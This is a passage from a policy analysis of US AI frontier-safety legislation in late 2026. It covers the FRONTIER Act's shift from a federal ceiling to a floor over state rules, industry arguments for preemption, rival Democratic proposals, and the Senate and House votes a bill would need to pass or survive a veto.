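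States can also correct their mistakes faster. In May 2026, Illinois took 16 days to move its frontier bill from the first amendment to final passage, while Congress has yet to pass any law on frontier safety.

EPIC's main objection to the December 2025 order is that only Congress can authorise preemption, an argument that would not help it against a statute. The group would instead have to show that the federal protections were too weak, or that judges might read a word such as "developer" so broadly that the exceptions for privacy and civil rights law had little effect.

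The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants one national rulebook for AI. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, whereas requiring safety plans and audits from a few very large developers is unlikely to slow adoption much in ordinary businesses.

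The group's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the White House's call for a "minimally burdensome" standard and warned that restrictions out of proportion to the risk might lead to lawsuits. People who prefer light rules have a reason to dislike both versions of the FRONTIER Act, because both add heavy federal duties and the revision also leaves companies subject to stricter state laws.

The main political weakness of a floor is that industry would take on federal regulation and get little certainty in return, so companies that could accept the July bill may fight the new one. Congress could offer them a smaller concession by requiring states to accept a single federal incident report or audit, while leaving states free to ask for more. SB 53 already lets California accept a federal incident report if the federal standard is about as strict as its own.

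Other Democrats have set their own terms. Lieu is willing to let federal rules displace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", but says he would reject a ceiling. He is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that sets its own floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a much stricter plan from Jayapal, of Washington. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The FRONTIER Act looks moderate by comparison, which may help Trahan with Republicans who expect to lose the argument for having no rules.

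### The position in December 2026

The Democrats who will control Congress from January have not settled who will write an AI law. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. The FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It does not appear to have had the November hearing Obernolte hoped for. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

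The House has a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. More than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write bills and look into the causes when AI systems malfunction, but a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor.

Beyer also backs a competing proposal. On the day Trahan released her revision, he joined Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in publishing an outline for an AI safety law that *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls sweeping. Maloy gives the outline a Republican supporter, which Trahan's revision may not have.

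Democrats will need Republican votes whichever bill they choose. They will hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach the usual 60 votes. Trump could then veto the bill, and a law that left stricter state rules standing would deny him the preemption he has sought since 2025. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, with the 259 House seats they had won by 1 December, 31 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Trahan could win back some Republicans by restoring the ceiling, but she would risk losing the support of Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus from January, and of the safety groups that asked for a floor.
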